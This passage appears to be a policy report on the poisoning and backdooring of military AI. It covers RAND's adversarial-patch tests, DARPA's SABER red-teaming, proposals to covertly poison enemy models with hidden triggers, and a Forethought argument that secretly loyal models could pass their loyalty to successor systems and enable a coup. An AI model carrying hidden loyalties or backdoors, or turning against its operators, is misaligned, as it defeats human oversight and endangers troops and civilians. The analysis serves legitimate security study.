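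The drones are inaccurate despite their autonomy. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov says they now hit Kyiv practically "at random". An attack on 2 December killed at least nine people. It is unclear whether the drones use a trained model, because software can also use fixed formulas to match pictures of the ground.

To turn autonomous drones against their owner, an attacker has to corrupt their software or data before launch instead of forging signals in flight. Forging a signal requires a transmitter within range, the effect usually ends when the transmission does, and the owner soon sees drones going astray. Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage in electronic warfare is temporary. A poisoned recognition model could affect every drone in the fleet at once, with no transmitter nearby, and the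 owner might notice nothing until the trigger appeared. An enemy who altered stored maps before launch could also misdirect every drone that carried them. A fully autonomous drone also can't receive an order to stop.

So far the evidence favours letting drones navigate autonomously. Spoofing has sent hundreds of drones off course, while no public case shows an enemy using a learned backdoor in a weapon. The case for autonomy is weaker in choosing targets, because the drone then depends on the kind of learned labels that researchers have managed to poison. The patrol drone could navigate by its own camera and still need a signed order before each shot. An enemy could then disarm it by jamming the radio, and the army would have to accept that some hostile trucks would get through. Russia can tolerate drones that strike at random in Kyiv because everything beneath them belongs to its enemy,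 but an army patrolling its own supply road would risk hitting its own troops.

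## Military tests, expert judgements and law

No enemy is publicly known to have used a learned backdoor in a weapon. Some experts take this as a sign that such attacks are too awkward for a real war, where an enemy has simpler ways to fool a machine. Others think an army could already be using poisoned models without knowing it.

### RAND's case that simpler methods work better

RAND, a US research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, tested several attacks. Its report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies.

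The researchers based the study on an imagined contest in which one side, Blue, uses cameras, radar and intercepted radio traffic to search for a valuable vehicle belonging to the other side, Red. AI screens the data, and people review what it finds. They assumed that Red couldn't get into Blue's network, because an enemy who could would also have more destructive options. Red therefore had to change the physical scene or its own transmissions.

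The first test measured how much Red needs to know to attack a classifier. The researchers trained a small one on a public set of tiny photographs, and it labelled 73% of clean images correctly. They then attacked it under five assumptions about how much Red knew.

| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |
| The design only | 15% |
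| The training data only | 16% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The complete model | 8% |

Keeping the model secret gave little protection here. But the attacker could alter every pixel, and the photographs were so alike that it was easy to train a good substitute model for practising the attack.

The attacks did much worse outdoors. The researchers drove a Jeep through high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (122 metres). They designed colourful patches with full knowledge of the three detectors that would analyse the video. Patches added digitally cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patches confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields to fool real surveillance aircraft,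 which watch from much further away. That estimate also depends on the camera, since a lens that shows a truck in detail will also show a patch on its roof.

They also calculated that a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds (100 frames at 30 frames a second), which is often enough for Blue to track the vehicle. But the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

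The researchers simulated putting small metal reflectors on top of vehicles to fool radar. The reflectors cut a detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Because the reflectors are bright, they would also help Blue locate the vehicles.

The finding that simpler measures can beat adversarial attacks comes mainly from a test in which Red altered voice recordings to stop software from identifying the speaker.

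| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise, computed to fool a model | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The researchers acknowledge that this comparison put the adversarial noise at a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. In tests on transcription, it could succeed every time. It failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, but they cite a newer method that worked over the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory trials.

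Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several sensors, though not by simple majority vote. They cite the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her.

RAND studied how to hide a vehicle from detectors, not how to make a friendly one register as hostile. The study did not test data poisoning, decoys or any attack delivered through Blue's network. Its results are good evidence that a printed patch would have struggled to hide a moving vehicle from the aerial detectors of 2022. They don't carry over to a backdoor, because an attacker who influences training can choose a trigger large enough to see from far away. They also don't cover the language models that military staffs now use.

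### SABER's exercises with vehicles and drones

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has also questioned whether laboratory attacks would work in war, but it treats the answer as unknown. Its *SABER* programme page states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

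SABER pays for a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the two-year plan: four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine months with drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) to expect a start in early November 2025. On that schedule, the ground exercises would finish around December 2026 and the drone exercises around September 2027.

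DARPA told bidders that each exercise lasts at least a week and that the red team's access ranges from full knowledge of the system to almost none. The red team can use physical patches, hacking or radio equipment to reach the AI, and the vehicles it attacks carry several kinds of sensor. DARPA promised to test "poisoned data pipelines", but didn't guarantee that the vehicles' operators would retrain the AI on the red team's data, which is realistic because a real enemy couldn't be sure of that either.

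SABER excludes large language models and cyber attacks on command posts, so it won't show whether an enemy could mislead a planner or forge an order. Its score measures how far the red team degrades the vehicle and its supervisor's decisions. Both a vehicle stopping in a ditch and one driving at friendly troops could count as successes for the red team, so an overall score wouldn't show how often a system turned on its own side. Participants need security clearance, and DARPA has to approve anything they publish, so outsiders may see only part of the results.

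### The case for assuming that some poisoning will happen

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), disagrees with RAND about how seriously to take the threat. It calls poisoning "a practical method" and no longer a hypothetical weakness.

Armies build AI from public datasets, open models and shared software, and Hershkovitz argues that an enemy who corrupts one of these can reach many systems without entering a military network. The enemy could plant a backdoor triggered by something that appears only in war, such as a certain kind of radio interference, which peacetime tests would never include. Defenders can't deter anyone from using a backdoor they can't see. Satellites are a particular worry because nobody can easily check what a poisoned classifier reports from orbit. Even a suspicion of poisoning could help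 the enemy if it leads commanders to slow down or abandon their AI tools.

Most of these steps fit the experiments on poisoning, but the evidence that an enemy has taken them against an army is much weaker. Hershkovitz relies on four main cases:

- In 2016, users quickly changed the behaviour of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations.
- Researchers showed how attackers could tamper with Wikipedia and with LAION, a large image dataset.
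- The Pravda network, which has links to Russia, spreads manipulated content that language models may absorb.
- A research study poisoned a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

The second and fourth examples are demonstrations by researchers. The other two were real cases of manipulation, but neither is known to have involved a hidden trigger or a weapon.

The memorandum's claims about the battlefield also go beyond some of its sources. Hershkovitz writes that poisoned training data can cause false identifications that lead to friendly fire, and cites RAND's study among others. RAND tested neither poisoning nor false identifications. Hershkovitz also describes a sticker that made models misread a stop sign "reliably" as an example of latent poisoning, but the cited 2018 experiment was an evasion attack on unpoisoned models.

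Military decision aids sort through large amounts of data and help staff choose what to do. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn that relying on these tools makes corrupting the data a possible military strategy, with consequences for civilians who use the same kinds of data. Their examples include the Maven Smart System, which US forces have used for targeting in the conflict with Iran, and similar tools in Russia, China and Israel. An enemy may not need to tamper with such a system's training, because false input data could lead even a sound model to recommend shelling a friendly convoy.

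*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's armed forces train troops in "counter-AI warfare", which includes disguising vehicles from sensors and feeding poisoned data to an opponent. Military leaders also drill their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong. This training is good evidence that China intends to use these methods, but it doesn't show whether they work.

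Hershkovitz advises those in charge of military AI to assume that some poisoning will occur. He also advises them to record where data came from and how it entered the system, hold war games in which the AI's answers are plausible but unreliable, and decide beforehand what to do when they no longer trust it. For the patrol drones, that could mean requiring confirmation from a second source before any shot.

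The second source has to be independent of the first. If two classifiers each have an independent 5% chance of being poisoned, the chance that both are poisoned is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). If the army fine-tuned both from the same public model, that chance could be close to 5%.

The advice also has a drawback, which follows from Hershkovitz's own argument. Staff who assume that every answer may be poisoned will work more slowly, and an enemy would benefit from the delay without having to poison anything. An army could limit the delay by making the extra checks only for decisions it can't undo, such as firing a weapon.

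### Conti's proposal to poison enemy systems

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that US agencies secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, even in peacetime. His main example is an enemy drone that fails to recognise US equipment. Under US law, such covert action needs a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress.

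Conti thinks a person inside the enemy's programme would deliver the poison most reliably, though he calls this the hardest and riskiest route. An agent in a laboratory, a contractor's office or a data archive could add small distortions over a long period, or plant a backdoor that stays inactive until war.

He makes the fairly modest claim that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". This is consistent with the AutoDetect experiment on military vehicles, where the attack required poisoning a very large share of the data. He also expects a benefit if the enemy merely loses faith in its AI and goes back to slower human decisions. But the two aims conflict, because the enemy has to suspect poisoning to lose faith, and it will then start looking for the source.

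He lists retaliation among the risks. He considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military and defence companies use open, commercial and foreign data, and he warns that poisoned US systems could misidentify friendly forces. Poisoned data in a public dataset could also harm the side that planted it. For example, if US agents corrupted a collection of vehicle photographs that Chinese developers use, an American contractor might download it too.

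A poisoned weapon could also kill civilians. Conti recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, which would reduce the danger. But he expects some enemies to keep using weapons they know to be unreliable, and he counts their misfires among the benefits. A misfire over a city could hit an apartment block. He acknowledges that the enemy might then blame the United States, especially if enemy forces had found traces of the operation.

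He is least convincing on escalation. He says poisoning would let the United States shape a future battlefield "without direct confrontation or overt escalation". This is true only while the operation stays secret. A government that finds a foreign backdoor in its targeting system can't easily tell a precaution from the first step of an attack, and might strike before it loses the use of its weapons. Hershkovitz shares this worry from the defender's side, because backdoors planted in peacetime give neither government a chance to signal or back down.

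### Who is responsible when a manipulated weapon kills

Conti treats the law of war as a guide for covert work in peacetime, when it isn't binding. But a backdoor planted in peacetime may activate during a war, when the law does apply and the saboteur can no longer withdraw it.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Those duties normally fall on the side that fires. Who has them is less clear when that side fires a weapon that an enemy has manipulated to hit a target of the enemy's choosing.

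The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposed an answer in *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024). Responsibility should pass to the author of a measure against AI when that person could foresee the harm it would cause. Applied to the patrol drone, the test might give these results:

| What the enemy does | Foreseeable result | Who has the attacker's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises a tank so that the drone misses it | The drone flies on | The drone's owner, for anything it does attack |
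| Makes friendly fuel tankers register as hostile | A strike on a tanker and anyone nearby | The enemy |
| Makes civilian buses register as hostile | A strike on civilians | The enemy, who has broken the law |
| Scrambles many labels at random | Strikes that nobody can predict in detail | Open to dispute |

A saboteur who makes an enemy army's drone kill that army's own soldiers has not necessarily committed a crime under the law of war, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets. The saboteur must still consider civilians near the target, just as a gunner must.

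The last row is the hard case because it depends on what "foreseeable" means. If it means that the saboteur could predict the particular victims, a careless saboteur would bear less responsibility than a careful one, which would encourage carelessness. A court could avoid this by asking whether a reasonable person would have expected random errors in an armed drone to kill civilians.

The army that owns the drone would still bear some responsibility if it had good reason to suspect tampering and fired anyway, because it would have failed to take feasible precautions. But applying the test also requires evidence of who manipulated the weapon and what they expected. As with the Patriot losses, investigators who find an ordinary fault that explains a strike may have no reason to look for sabotage.

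### When the supplier is the adversary

An army's AI supplier already has the access that an outside attacker would struggle to get. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, most plausibly the leaders of an AI company, could train models to be secretly loyal to them. If those models then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that armed forces depended on. A country's own military systems could then carry out a coup.

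The argument depends on the loyalty staying secret from coworkers as well as customers. Today many employees work on a model and could notice unusual training data. Davidson and colleagues expect that protection to weaken as AI takes over the employees' work.

Experiments support only part of this. Some planted backdoors survive safety training and escape detectors, but they mostly perform a narrow action after a trigger. A model with a secret loyalty would have to determine, in new situations, what helps its hidden principal and when to act, and each action would risk exposing it. Nobody has shown that a model can do this inside a real army without staff noticing.

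In 2026, Anthropic had a public dispute with the US military, which used its model Claude on classified networks. Claude was also part of Maven, where the military used it to speed up target analysis and simulate battles, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. The table lists the main events of the dispute. Most of the dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

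| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to drop its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares that using Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
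| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules against the blacklisting |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds Claude's exclusion by two votes to one |

In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during an operation if Anthropic thought the military had crossed the company's limits. Anthropic said it didn't have the access to do so.

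A supplier can openly refuse certain uses of its model, as Anthropic did in its contract. It can also switch the model off, which leaves the army without a tool but doesn't turn the tool against it. Only a third action, secretly changing the model to work against its users, is sabotage in this report's sense. The contract dispute is evidence only that a supplier may openly refuse certain uses.

Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January. This suggests that the company wasn't watching operations as they happened and so would find it hard to interfere with a particular one. But the report doesn't rule out a backdoor in a later version of the tools.

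The two courts reached different results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the order still let the Pentagon choose another supplier.

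The appeals court then upheld the exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by that law. The court was judging whether officials had enough reason to act, and it did not find that Anthropic had tampered with a model. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling. The Washington court has no authority over the one in California, so its decision did not by itself cancel the earlier order.

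Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that by late October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They cite reports that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models but struggling to remove Claude from important systems.

A new supplier has much the same opportunity for sabotage as the old one. An army can reduce this opportunity by keeping the weights on its own computers, recording a checksum of the file, and testing each update before installing it. The checksum would reveal any change made after delivery, but not a backdoor already in the file when it arrived.

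### Disagreements about fact and about acceptable risk

RAND and Hershkovitz disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly discuss different attacks. An army could be in serious danger from a poisoned public model even if printed patches were nearly useless against its surveillance aircraft.

RAND and Hershkovitz differ over how an enemy would get in. RAND left out attacks through Blue's network, while Hershkovitz thinks the enemy can go around the network by corrupting material the army later downloads. An army could settle much of this by tracing how much of its training data and how many of its base models came from outside. SABER could help settle whether attacks that work in a laboratory also work on moving vehicles outdoors.

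Better facts wouldn't end every disagreement. Suppose everyone agreed that the patrol drones save 20 soldiers a year from ambushes, but that each year an enemy has a 1% chance of triggering a backdoor across the fleet and killing 500. The backdoor would kill an average of five soldiers a year, so an army that counted only average deaths would keep flying the drones. A commander might still ground them, because those 500 would die together at a moment the enemy chose, perhaps in the first hour of an offensive.

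Conti's proposal involves a similar choice, since he accepts some risk to foreign civilians and to trust in AI to protect US troops. Someone could agree with his estimate of those risks and still think they are too high.

The Anthropic dispute involves both kinds of disagreement. Whether the company could change a deployed model is a factual question that engineers could answer by checking who controls the computers and the updates. Even if they found that it couldn't, the Pentagon would still object to a supplier setting limits on lawful operations, and Anthropic would still object to fully autonomous weapons.
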